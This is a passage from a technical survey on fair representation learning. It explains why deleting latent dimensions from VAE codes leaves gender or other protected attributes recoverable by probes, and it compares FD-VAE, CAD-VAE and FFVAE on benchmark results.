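| Adversarial training | 7.6 | 10.7 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
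| FD-VAE | 1.3 | 4.9 | 64.1 | 63.5 |

The deletion baselines narrowed the equal opportunity gap by about a quarter with little loss of accuracy. FD-VAE nearly closed the gap, and its balanced accuracy was less than two points below the ordinary VAE's. Adversarial training, which removes gender from the whole code instead of one block, came second.

Most of FD-VAE's improvement comes from its extra classifiers rather than its third block. When Park and colleagues added only these classifiers to the two-block FFVAE, the equal opportunity gap fell from 15.0 to 3.4 points and accuracy rose to 64.1%, the same as for the full model. Adding a mutual block and then deleting it along with the protected block lowered the gap to 1.8 points and accuracy to 60.3%. Passing the mutual block unfiltered to the downstream classifier instead raised accuracy to 67.1% but widened the gap to 19.8 points, so the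 shared features account for much of both the accuracy and the unfairness.

Some of the classifiers with small gaps are of little use. Park and colleagues used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, to build a training set in which four-fifths of the people under 35 were women and four-fifths of the older people were men. On a balanced test set, FD-VAE had an equal opportunity gap of 2.0 points for predicting age group, compared with 23.2 for FactorVAE with deletion. But FD-VAE's accuracy was 54.1%, barely better than chance, and FactorVAE's was 54.6%.

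Wavy hair in CelebA is a more extreme case. According to *README*, the 2020 preprint on FD-VAE, a classifier using the ordinary VAE's code recognized wavy hair in 52.7% of the women and 5.5% of the men who had it. With FD-VAE, it recognized wavy hair in 17.2% of these women and 3.8% of these men. The gap shrank from 47.1 to 13.4 points almost entirely because the classifier now missed most of the wavy-haired women too.

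FD-VAE is also less flexible than FFVAE. Its encoder needs target labels during training, so a new prediction task requires a new encoder. Its separation is incomplete, since a classifier could still predict gender from the target block with 63.0% accuracy.

### CAD-VAE: keeping only the target block

In the experiments, CAD-VAE's blocks for the target, the protected attribute and the information they share had 32 dimensions each, and its fourth block, for everything else, had 416. *CAD-VAE* passes only the target block to the downstream classifier and discards the other 480 dimensions, including the shared block, rather than deleting just a few sensitive dimensions.

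During training, one classifier predicts the target from the target and shared blocks, and another predicts the protected attribute from the protected and shared blocks. Because both classifiers can use the shared block, the information in it doesn't have to be duplicated in the other two. One opposing classifier learns to predict the protected attribute from the target block, and another learns to predict the target from the protected block. The encoder is trained to produce codes that leave these opposing classifiers as uncertain as possible, which for gender means predictions close to 50:50. A further penalty discourages the encoder from putting everything about both labels in the shared block.

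The goal is to make the predicted target and the predicted attribute independent given the shared block, which means that the conditional mutual information between them is zero. The training penalty does not guarantee this, because its derivation replaces part of the conditional mutual information with a lower bound, and reducing a lower bound need not reduce the quantity it bounds.

The AAAI 2026 version of *CAD-VAE* reports 93.9% accuracy for predicting smiling on CelebA, with an equalized odds gap of 0.021 between men and women and a demographic parity distance of 0.065. FFVAE had 89.2% accuracy, a gap of 0.076 and a distance of 0.072. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, not their average. CAD-VAE's advantage in demographic parity is uncertain, because the 2025 preprint reports a distance of 0.112 for it on the same task, while FFVAE's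 figures are the same in both versions.

In the published version, CAD-VAE ranks first in accuracy and equalized odds on all four image data sets, but never in demographic parity. This may be because the experimenters tuned every method to minimize the equalized odds gap. Tuning the same models for demographic parity might produce a different ranking.

Smiling is also an easy target. For attractiveness, the preprint reports an equalized odds gap of 0.268, a demographic parity distance of 0.290 and an accuracy of 77.3%. FFVAE is worse on all three, at 0.359, 0.310 and 74.9%, but a distance of 0.290 is still large for a model built to be fair.

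An experiment with colored digits shows the effect of correlation more directly. In the standard version, each digit has its own color in 70% of the training images, while the colors in the test images are random. The task is to recognize the digit, with color as the protected attribute. The experimenters then raised the share to 95%:

| Model | Accuracy, standard version (%) | Accuracy at 95% (%) | Demographic parity distance, standard version | Distance at 95% |
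|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 95.2 | 74.4 | 0.092 | 0.213 |
| CAD-VAE | 98.4 | 86.7 | 0.108 | 0.167 |

Both models got worse, but FFVAE got worse by more, as one would expect if CAD-VAE's separate block for shared information helps most when there is a lot of it. However, the comparison does not isolate the block's effect, because CAD-VAE also used digit labels to train its encoder.

Stronger penalties cannot remove the conflict. On CelebA, increasing the weight on CAD-VAE's separation penalty at first improved both accuracy and fairness. Past a certain weight, fairness kept improving but accuracy fell, probably because the target block was losing information about the target. *CAD-VAE* describes fully fair disentanglement as impossible under realistic conditions, since some features bear on both the target and the protected attribute. A mustache, for example, correlates with both gender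 and attractiveness in CelebA. If it is encoded in the target block, that block reveals gender, and if it is encoded in the protected block, the classifier can't use it. With a shared block, the engineer still has to choose after training whether to discard the mustache, as CAD-VAE does, or try to filter gender out of it, as FD-VAE does.

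## Why the attribute survives the deletion

FFVAE, FD-VAE and CAD-VAE are trained with attribute labels to keep information about gender out of the dimensions that the downstream classifier uses. Training an encoder without labels does not enforce this separation, so deleting the dimension that tracks gender best may change little.

### Weak traces add up

Suppose half of a population are women and an encoder maps each person to a ten-dimensional code. Within each group, the dimensions are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The women's mean is 1.2 higher than the men's in the first dimension and 0.4 higher in each of the other nine. The correlation with gender is 0.51 for the first dimension and 0.20 for each of the others, so an engineer who deletes a single dimension will choose the first.

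A probe that uses one dimension is most accurate with a threshold halfway between the two group means. If the means differ by δ, the probe misclassifies a person whose value lies more than δ/2 from their own group's mean, toward the other group's. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(δ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. This is Φ(0.6), or 73%, for the first dimension and Φ(0.2), or 58%, for each of the others.

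A probe can also add up the nine weak dimensions. The women's mean total is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 higher than the men's. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a standard deviation of √9 = 3. The gap is 3.6/3 = 1.2 standard deviations, the same as in the first dimension, and the accuracy is again 73%.

When the gaps differ, the best probe weights each dimension by its gap δᵢ. The weighted total then has a gap of Σδᵢ² between the groups and a standard deviation of √(Σδᵢ²). Dividing one by the other gives

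d = √(Σδᵢ²), accuracy = Φ(d/2)

so d is the length of the vector of mean differences. For all ten dimensions, d = √(1.44 + 9 × 0.16) = 1.70.

| Dimensions available to the probe | d | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.70 | 80 |
| The first | 1.20 | 73 |
| The other nine | 1.20 | 73 |
| One of the nine | 0.40 | 58 |

Deleting the most revealing dimension lowers the probe's accuracy only a quarter of the way from 80% to the 50% of random guessing. Deleting four of the weak dimensions as well still leaves the accuracy at 67%. Longer codes can reveal more, since a probe could reach 94% accuracy with 60 dimensions that each have a gap of 0.4.

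A penalty on total correlation would do little about this code, because the correlation between any two of the weak dimensions is only 0.04 over the whole population. The Gaussian formula that gave 0.51 nats for two dimensions with a correlation of 0.8 gives about 0.06 nats for all ten dimensions together.

These figures assume that the dimensions are independent within each group. If every pair of the nine had a within-group correlation of 0.5, their evidence would largely overlap, and the probe's accuracy would be 61% instead of 73%. But correlation can also help a probe. Suppose one dimension has a gap of 0.4, another has no gap, and the two have a within-group correlation of 0.9. The second dimension doesn't predict gender by itself, but the probe can use it to estimate and subtract most of the noise in the first, which raises accuracy from 58% to 68%.

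### Copies and combinations

An encoder might also store the attribute twice. If z₁ and z₂ are both 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, either one is enough to determine gender, so the probe remains 100% accurate after the other is deleted.

The KL penalty somewhat discourages exact copies in a VAE, because each copy adds to the penalty. Suppose the decoder needs this value of 1 or −1 with a noise variance of 0.01. A single dimension can encode it with a penalty of 2.31 nats. Two copies with a noise variance of 0.02 each are equally precise once the decoder averages them, but their combined penalty is 3.93 nats. Training an encoder without the KL penalty does not discourage copies in this way.

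In the opposite case, only a combination of dimensions reveals the attribute, as z₂ and z₃ did in the earlier table of four types of people. Computer scientists call this relationship XOR, or "exclusive or", because the person is a man if exactly one of the two is positive. Deleting either dimension would remove all the information the pair contains about gender, but each has zero correlation with gender, so the engineer has no reason to delete it.

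The same thing can happen less obviously with Gaussian codes. Suppose two dimensions each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 among women and −0.8 among men. Each dimension alone has the same distribution for women as for men, and the two are uncorrelated over the whole population, so a total correlation computed from a fitted Gaussian is zero. Yet a probe that predicts "woman" whenever the two values have the same sign is right 80% of the time.

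### Training does not tie an attribute to one axis

Whether a real encoder produces codes like these depends on its training. The standard VAE objective rewards accurate reconstructions and codes that stay close to the prior, and neither goal requires gender to have its own dimension.

Locatello and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions* that, for a vector z of two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged but have ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j.

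The proof constructs such functions in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the vector by a rotation or reflection matrix that has no zero entries. The result is still a vector of independent standard Gaussians, but every entry now mixes all the factors.
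4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

A decoder that first applies the inverse of f produces the same images with the same probabilities. A training method that uses only the images therefore cannot distinguish the two codes, so its result is wrong for at least one of them.

The earlier example with age and lighting needs only step 3, because both factors were already standard Gaussians. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the code (1.2, −0.4), which stands for an older person in slightly dim light, into (1.13, 0.57). The engineer deletes the first number. The second is positive, so a probe correctly predicts that the person is in the older half of the population. When a remaining dimension has a correlation of ρ with age, this kind of prediction is correct with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Here ρ is about 0.71, so the probability is 75%. Without the rotation, deleting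 the age dimension would have left the probe at 50%.

More dimensions allow more thorough mixing. In a ten-dimensional code, one of the matrices from the proof spreads age evenly, so the absolute correlation between age and each dimension is 0.32. A probe that uses any single dimension is then 60% accurate. Deleting one dimension leaves the probe's accuracy at 90%, and deleting five leaves it at 75%.

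The theorem rules out a method that works for every conceivable data set, but a method could still succeed on photographs, which may have some structure that training can exploit. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models of six kinds on seven data sets of synthetic or otherwise simple images. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, and the objective together with the strength of its penalty explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. An engineer could therefore train the same model twice and find an attribute isolated in one code and spread out in the other. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

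### Why some axes are better than others

VAEs isolate factors more often than one might expect from the theorem. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this to the encoder's noise. The encoder outputs one variance per dimension and no covariances, so its noise is independent across dimensions. Rotating a code also rotates its noise, which generally makes the noise correlated across dimensions. A standard encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so the rotated code is no longer an equally good solution.

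They illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three pixel values, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the code causes an average squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

in the pixels, where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². The KL penalty makes precision expensive. To represent a fixed budget, hold the product of the two variances at 1. The error is then at least 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5, and the model reaches this minimum by encoding x precisely and y roughly. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coefficients are 30.5 and 22.5. Both dimensions now matter about equally, so neither can be imprecise, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4.

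Training therefore favors codes in which the dimensions differ in importance and change the image in directions at right angles to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, selects directions in a similar way. Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder output a full set of covariances. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, found a similar drop with a more flexible noise distribution. A different disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, a data set of rendered objects in a colored room.

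But the axes that training favors need not line up with the protected attribute. Suppose one unit of apparent age makes the hair region of a photograph 3 units brighter and leaves the face region unchanged, while one unit of lighting brightens both regions by 2. Age and lighting are independent, but their effects on the pixels, (3, 0) and (2, 2), are not at right angles. If each factor has its own dimension, the smallest possible error under the same budget is 17.0. Rotating the axes by 43 degrees puts the dimensions' effects at right angles and lowers the error to 12.0. The mechanism that isolated x in the previous example now favors mixing age and lighting. If the engineer deletes the dimension more correlated with age, the remaining one still has a correlation of 0.68 with age, and a probe can use it to tell whether someone is in the older or younger half of the population 74% of the time.

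If two factors have equally strong effects at right angles to each other, every rotation of the axes gives the same error, so the mechanism doesn't favor any particular axes.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, argue that VAEs score well on dSprites and Shapes3D because the factors of these data sets happen to line up with the axes that VAEs favor. They altered each image slightly, preserving the factors but changing the directions in which similar images differ. The disentanglement scores of the leading VAE methods dropped drastically, while a method that does not use a VAE performed as well as before. In photographs of people, gender affects many parts of a face at once, and nothing ensures that it lines up with a favored axis.

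*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler factor, color, in the VAEs of five recent image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. These VAEs encode an image as a grid with 4 to 32 numbers, or channels, at each position. The researchers added a constant to one channel across the whole grid and decoded the result. A single channel usually shifted the image along a mixture of colors, and several channels could shift it in similar directions. Large shifts also altered edges and textures. Deleting one channel would therefore leave some of the information about a color in place and remove other information as well. The KL penalty in such models has a weight of about one millionth, so it pushes them to use separate axes much less strongly than it pushes the β-VAEs in the fairness experiments.

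### What newer theorems require

Several recent results show that training without labels can recover the true factors under additional assumptions. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not make those assumptions, so these results do not contradict it.

Simon and colleagues assume that, at every point, different factors change the data in directions at right angles to each other, and they add a technical condition on how these directions may vary. If the factors are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, any model that meets the assumptions and matches the data recovers the factors, except for their order and scale. The 45-degree rotation of age and lighting does not contradict this result, because both factors are Gaussian. The example with effects of (3, 0) and (2, 2) does not contradict it either, because those effects are not at right angles.

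In their main experiments, Simon and colleagues used synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained with a penalty that enforced right angles often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while the same models without it consistently failed. They say that enforcing the condition efficiently in high dimensions is still an open problem. The theorem also concerns factors that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover an attribute recorded as yes or no.

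*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) tests training a plain autoencoder and then applying independent component analysis, a classical technique that rotates data to make its dimensions as independent as possible. On synthetic images, this outperformed specialized disentanglement models most of the time. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves that blocks of dimensions can be recovered, whereas most earlier theorems assumed one dimension per factor. Recovering a block would be enough for deletion, since an engineer can delete the whole block, but someone still has to show that photographs of people satisfy the assumptions.

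### Correlated factors

The factors in the examples so far were independent, but many factors in photographs are not, and the usual VAE prior then works against giving each its own dimension. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* for a model whose latent dimensions are independent under the prior. Suppose the true factors are dependent and some smooth, invertible function converts their distribution into the prior. Then the model can reach the best possible likelihood if and only if its code is entangled, meaning that some latent dimension depends on more than one factor.

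The reasoning is as follows:

1. In a disentangled code, each dimension depends on a single factor.
2. The prior draws the dimensions independently, so the factors in the images that the model generates are independent too.
3. The true factors are dependent, so the model generates some combinations too often and others too rarely.
4. The resulting loss in average log-likelihood is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the model's, which is greater than zero.

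With the hair-length proportions used earlier, a disentangled model would generate long-haired men as often as long-haired women. Its loss would be at least 0.33 bits per photograph, the mutual information between gender and hair length.

An entangled code does not have to defeat deletion, however. Let age a and the grayness of a person's hair h be standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. Two codes that satisfy the prior perfectly are

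u = (a + h)/1.90, v = (a − h)/0.63

and

u = a, v = (h − 0.8a)/0.6

In each code, u and v are independent standard Gaussians, and both codes are entangled because at least one dimension depends on both factors. In the first code, u has a correlation of 0.95 with age and v has a correlation of 0.32. After u is deleted, a probe on v can still tell whether a person is in the older half of the population 60% of the time. The deletion also removes 90% of the variance in grayness, which the downstream classifier may need. In the second code, v records how gray a person's hair is for their age, so deleting u removes all the information about age and nothing else. The likelihood alone does not favor either code, so FFVAE uses labels to steer training toward the second kind.

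Träuble and colleagues found that when two factors were strongly correlated, models trained without labels typically encoded their shared variation in one latent dimension and deviations from it in another.

Their study covered 4,260 models, 2,880 of which they trained without any supervision. They created correlations by sampling the training images unevenly. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, object size correlated with viewing angle. A parameter σ set how far one factor strayed from the value predicted from the other, relative to its range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

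Entanglement was measured by training decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recording how much the trees relied on each latent dimension. Two factors get a high score if the trees rely heavily on the same dimensions to predict both. The table gives the average score for the correlated pair, with the median for all other pairs in parentheses. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm.

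| Data set and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

Stronger correlation increased entanglement on all three data sets, but by much more on Shapes3D than on the other two. The large effect on Shapes3D was not limited to one pair of factors, since two other pairs, object color with size and object color with viewing angle, scored 0.29 and 0.25 at σ = 0.2. Weakly correlated factors remained largely separate, so this problem may not arise for a protected attribute that correlates only weakly with everything else, though gender in CelebA is not such an attribute.

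Ordinary disentanglement scores average over all the factors, so they can be high even when two factors are mixed. Of the 180 models that Träuble and colleagues trained on the most strongly correlated version of Shapes3D, even the one with the best overall score mixed size and viewing angle in two dimensions, though it separated the other factors well. A small number of labels is often enough to separate the mixed factors after training, but this means transforming the dimensions rather than deleting them.

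### Too few dimensions

A code may also have fewer dimensions than the images have factors. Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten dimensions, which is ample for the five factors of dSprites. CelebA has 40 labels, and these leave out much of what distinguishes one photograph from another, such as lighting and background. With only ten dimensions, the encoder cannot give each factor its own dimension, so it has to omit some factors and combine others.

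The number of usable latent dimensions is often smaller than the nominal number, because some dimensions collapse to the prior. Rolínek and colleagues saw this early in training in all their tests. The mixed dimensions that Clapham and colleagues identified complicate the count further. A mixed dimension could track gender in some photographs and hold almost no information in others, so its average correlation with gender would understate what it reveals about some people.

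In the example where age brightens the hair region and lighting brightens the whole picture, a single dimension can account for 85% of the variation in the pixels. That dimension correlates at 0.74 with age and 0.68 with lighting. Deleting it discards most of the information about lighting, but keeping it lets a probe identify the older half of the population 76% of the time. Such mixing could also help explain why Zhao and colleagues found more overlap than expected by chance between the CLIP dimensions most important for gender and those most important for race or age.

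Adding dimensions may not help, because a factor can then spread across several of them. Santamaria and colleagues found the clearest separation of color in autoencoders with only three channels, where one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled color. In models with more channels, color was usually spread over several correlated ones. No experiment described here varies only the number of latent dimensions in a face model, so the best number for deletion is unknown.

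### Proxies with dimensions of their own

Even if training overcame all these difficulties and gave gender, hair length and every other factor a separate dimension, deleting the gender dimension would still leave hair length. A probe could predict gender from hair length alone with the 82.5% accuracy calculated earlier. If 55% of the women but only 5% of the men also wore makeup, and makeup was unrelated to hair length within each gender, a probe that used both features would reach 86%.

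This is not a failure of training, since a separate dimension for hair length is just what disentanglement is supposed to achieve.

A second theorem by Simon and colleagues shows that better separation would not solve this problem. The theorem allows the factors to depend on one another, as long as every combination of values is possible, even if rare, and the factors still affect the data in directions at right angles. A model can then recover the factors without labels, provided that it also learns how they depend on one another. Simon and colleagues give gender and hair length as an example of distinct but dependent concepts. If a model recovered both, the two dimensions would be exactly as dependent as gender and hair length are in the data. The theorem would help an engineer find and delete the gender dimension, but the hair-length dimension would still contain information about gender.

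Giving each factor its own dimension and making the dimensions left after deletion independent of gender are separate goals, and they conflict when other factors correlate with gender. A code with one factor per dimension is easy to interpret but keeps proxies such as hair length intact. If the remaining dimensions are independent of gender, as FFVAE's penalty encourages, they can record hair length only relative to others of the same gender.

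Creager and colleagues measured the part of the leakage that comes from proxies on DSpritesUnfair, where shape correlates with horizontal position, by training a classifier to predict shape from the true values of the other factors. Its loss shows how much those factors reveal about shape, and a perfectly disentangled code would leak that much even after the shape dimension was deleted. When FFVAE was trained without shape labels, which makes it much like FactorVAE, shape was slightly harder to predict from the remaining dimensions than from the true factors. Adding the labels and raising their weight made it harder still, so the code leaked less about shape than a perfectly disentangled one would have.

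The conflict is sharper for photographs than for shapes. An image of a person shows gender only through visible features such as hair, makeup and face shape. A dimension that tracks gender summarizes these features, and the decoder still needs their details. Creager and colleagues note that the three attributes they protected on CelebA all correlate strongly with other labels.

### Mean codes and sampled codes

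Even when the sampled codes look safe, the mean codes may not be. Sampling adds independent noise to each dimension, so the covariance of the sampled codes over a whole data set is

Cov(z) = Cov(μ) + average of diag(σ²)

where μ is the vector of means and diag(σ²) is a matrix with the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) points out, the noise for each input has no covariances, but the means can still be correlated in any way across inputs. Training brings the left-hand side close to the prior. If the noise is large, it can do that while leaving Cov(μ) far from diagonal.

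Suppose the means of two latent dimensions each have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9. If independent noise with a variance of 0.9 is added to each, the sampled codes have a variance of 1 and a correlation of only 0.09. By the Gaussian formula, the total correlation is 0.004 nats for the samples and 0.83 nats for the means. A total correlation penalty computed from the samples would therefore be almost zero, even though each mean explains 81% of the variance in the other.

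Locatello and colleagues found that as they strengthened the penalties, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, but that of the mean codes generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalizes covariances between the means. The total correlation of its mean codes was consistently low, but they estimated it by fitting Gaussians, which cannot detect XOR-like dependence.

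The noise can hide both the correlations and the protected attribute. Suppose the mean in one of the remaining dimensions is 0.3 for every woman and −0.3 for every man, and the noise has a variance of 0.91. A probe identifies a person's sex correctly 62% of the time from one sample, but always from the mean. The dimension contributes only 0.05 nats to the KL divergence, so an engineer might well dismiss it as unused.

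This would explain why Creager and colleagues' CelebA classifiers were more accurate but much less fair on mean codes. An engineer who measures leakage on sampled codes and then deploys a classifier on mean codes has not measured the leakage in the classifier's input.

Using sampled codes throughout is safer, but only if nobody can draw many samples for the same person. Averaging 25 samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth, which raises the probe's accuracy from 62% to 94% in the example above.

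## What probes recover from the remaining dimensions

Information about gender can survive the deletion for any of the reasons in the previous section, but an engineer needs a probe to check whether it has in a given code. In most of the published tests described here, the probe predicted gender much better than guessing, and in some it was almost always right. The measured leakage also depends on how the researchers set up the test.

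### The procedure

1. Train the encoder and freeze its weights.
2. Encode a separate set of people whose protected attribute is on record, and delete the sensitive dimensions from their codes.
3. Train a new probe on some of these people to predict the attribute from the remaining dimensions.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the others.
5. Train and test another probe in the same way on the full code.
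6. Compare both scores with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

The probe in step 3 has to be new because one trained on the full code may have relied on the deleted dimension. It could then fail even if the remaining dimensions predict gender almost as well. A classifier used to train the encoder is also unsuitable, because the encoder was trained to defeat that particular classifier. Step 4 needs different people because almost everyone still has a unique code after the deletion, so a large probe could memorize the gender of each person in its training set.

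When a probe clearly beats guessing on enough new people, its error rate e gives a minimum for the leakage. For an attribute a with two values and remaining dimensions r,

I(a; r) ≥ H(a) − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Here H(a) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the code. The probe computes its prediction from r alone, so the prediction cannot contain more information about a than r does. Given the prediction, at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about a remain, because the only unknown is whether the probe is wrong.

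A failed probe doesn't set a maximum on how much information about the protected attribute remains, since the probe may have been too simple or trained on too few examples. For instance, a linear probe would miss what z₂ and z₃ jointly reveal in the earlier table of four types of people.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

The problem also occurs with real data. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns during training which dimensions of a classifier's code to delete. They applied it to CelebA photographs encoded by CLIP, then probed the remaining dimensions for gender. Across four prediction tasks, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men, where guessing scores 50%) of between 50% and 64%. A neural network with two hidden layers scored between 89% and 97% on the same dimensions.

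The choice of probe can also change how methods compare. On the Adult data set, a linear probe scored 60.5% on FairSplit's remaining dimensions and at least 68.9% on the codes of eight other models. With the neural network, all nine scores were within 2.1 points of one another, including the score for a model with no debiasing. Shkabrii and colleagues say that their method reduces the dependence on the attribute but does not remove it. Their fairness guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so the gap between the two probes is not surprising.

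LEACE edits a code so that linear classifiers cannot predict an attribute from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear probe must therefore perform at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so this result is no evidence about leakage on new data.

A stronger nonlinear probe may recover more than a weaker one. *FairNVT* reports that adding hidden layers to its probe let it recover more of the protected attribute from the block the method keeps.

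### Baselines for the score

Accuracy can understate leakage when one group is much larger than the other. In the Gaussian example, the group means differ by 1.2 standard deviations on the first dimension. If 90% of the people are women, the most accurate probe on that dimension predicts "woman" for nearly everyone and is right 90.4% of the time, compared with 90% for always predicting "woman". Yet a threshold halfway between the means separates women from men with a balanced accuracy of 73%.

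The AUC also avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for "woman" than it gives a randomly chosen man. Chance level is 0.5, and in this example the AUC is 0.80 whatever the share of women. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) recommends AUC for probes because debiasing methods that seemed to remove information when judged by accuracy had removed very little when judged by AUC.

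A control can reveal mistakes in the test. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of models that encode recordings of brain activity, compares each probe with probes trained on random codes and on codes shuffled among the recordings. A shuffled code has no real connection to the person whose recording it is paired with, so if a probe trained on shuffled codes still appears to beat guessing, the setup is flawed.

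A code that is useful for predicting a target correlated with gender must leak some information about gender. Zhang and colleagues report that on CelebA, a classifier that reproduced the Attractive labels perfectly would have a demographic parity distance of 0.398 between men and women. Someone who knew only that label could therefore guess gender with a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.398)/2, or about 70%, and any code that predicts the label perfectly must allow at least that accuracy.

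*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a probe that scores above this figure, at 80% for example, has found something beyond the target label, but a score of 70% or lower does not rule this out. A code could predict attractiveness badly and leak gender through hair length instead.

### Gender in CelebA

Zhang and colleagues tested the deletion baseline on CelebA, using ten-dimensional codes from a FactorVAE and an ordinary VAE. Their probes had five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives the highest accuracy the probes reached.

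| Attribute | Encoder | Full code | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | FactorVAE | 0.798 | 0.736 |
| Gender | Ordinary VAE | 0.804 | 0.746 |
| "Male and Young" | FactorVAE | 0.752 | 0.690 |
| "Male and Young" | Ordinary VAE | 0.757 | 0.704 |

Zhang and colleagues do not give the guessing rates. About 58% of the photographs in CelebA show women, so always answering "woman" would score about 0.58. Deletion therefore removed only 29% of the probe's advantage over guessing for the FactorVAE and 26% for the ordinary VAE. By the bound above, the FactorVAE's remaining dimensions still contain at least 0.15 bits of information about gender. The fall in accuracy is similar to the fall from 80% to 73% in the ten-dimensional Gaussian example.

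FactorVAE's extra penalty, which is meant to separate the factors, made little difference to how well the probe did after the deletion. The probe was only one percentage point less accurate on the FactorVAE's code than on the ordinary VAE's. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so this gap could be due to chance.

The results for "Male and Young" are harder to interpret because it is unclear what the probe had to predict. About a quarter of the photographs show young men. If the task was to tell them apart from everyone else, always answering "no" would score about 0.74, which is better than either probe did after the deletion. If the task was to sort people into four groups by gender and age, always guessing the largest group, young women, would score about 0.51. The second reading seems more likely, since a trained probe rarely does much worse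 than guessing. On that reading, these codes also leak a good deal of information.

Zhang and colleagues ran the baseline to compare it with their own method, so they had little incentive to make it as strong as possible. They followed Creager and colleagues' procedure, which deletes one dimension for a single attribute and two for a combination. Deleting three or four of the ten dimensions would presumably have left less for the probe to find and reduced performance on the downstream task somewhat. The same concern applies to *README*, whose deletion baselines removed only one or two dimensions out of 60. Neither comparison shows how well deletion works when someone tunes the number of dimensions deleted.

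### Shape in DSpritesUnfair

Creager and colleagues tested their model, FFVAE, on DSpritesUnfair, the synthetic data set in which shape correlates with horizontal position. They trained two kinds of probe on each frozen encoder. One predicted shape from the sensitive dimension alone, to test whether that dimension encodes shape as intended. The other predicted shape from the remaining dimensions, to measure leakage. They reported each probe's loss instead of its accuracy, so a higher loss on the remaining dimensions means less leakage.

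Raising α, the weight on predicting the attribute from the sensitive dimension in FFVAE's training, made shape easier to predict from that dimension and harder to predict from the others. This fits the bound I(a; z) ≤ I(b; z) + H(a|b) from the section on FFVAE, because better predictions from b reduce H(a|b).

The remaining dimensions revealed slightly less about shape than the true values of the other factors did, even with α at zero. Either FFVAE had removed part of what position reveals about shape, or the probe had failed to detect it.

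The second possibility is plausible, because the classifier that Creager and colleagues used as a reference received clean factor values, whereas the probe had to infer them from the latent code. The small difference at α = 0 could therefore reflect the probe's harder task. The effect of α is more convincing, because every code was tested with the same kind of probe.

The published plot also has no line for a classifier that uses only the frequency of each shape. It therefore shows that FFVAE leaked less than the reference, but not how close the leakage came to zero. The curve combines all the FFVAE models trained for this experiment, so it does not show how much individual models varied. Creager and colleagues published this audit only for synthetic shapes, although they also trained FFVAE on CelebA and on the neighborhood crime data.

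### Age in Adult

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) found much more leakage from FFVAE in an independent benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They trained about 3,000 models with existing methods, ran FFVAE with its developers' released code, and thanked Creager for advice. They were not promoting a competing method, so they had less reason than Zhang and colleagues to make the baseline look bad.

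Reddy and colleagues compared FFVAE with two kinds of adversarial training. LAFTR trains the encoder against a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the whole code. CFair uses two such classifiers, one for each value of the target. On the Adult data set, the target was income and the protected attribute was whether a person's age fell in a certain range. They balanced the test sets, so guessing scores 0.50. For FFVAE, they gave the probe only the non-sensitive block.

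| Age range | People in test set | No debiasing | CFair (2 versions) | LAFTR (4 versions) | FFVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–43 | 7,336 | 0.66 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.93 |
| 32–35 | 1,708 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
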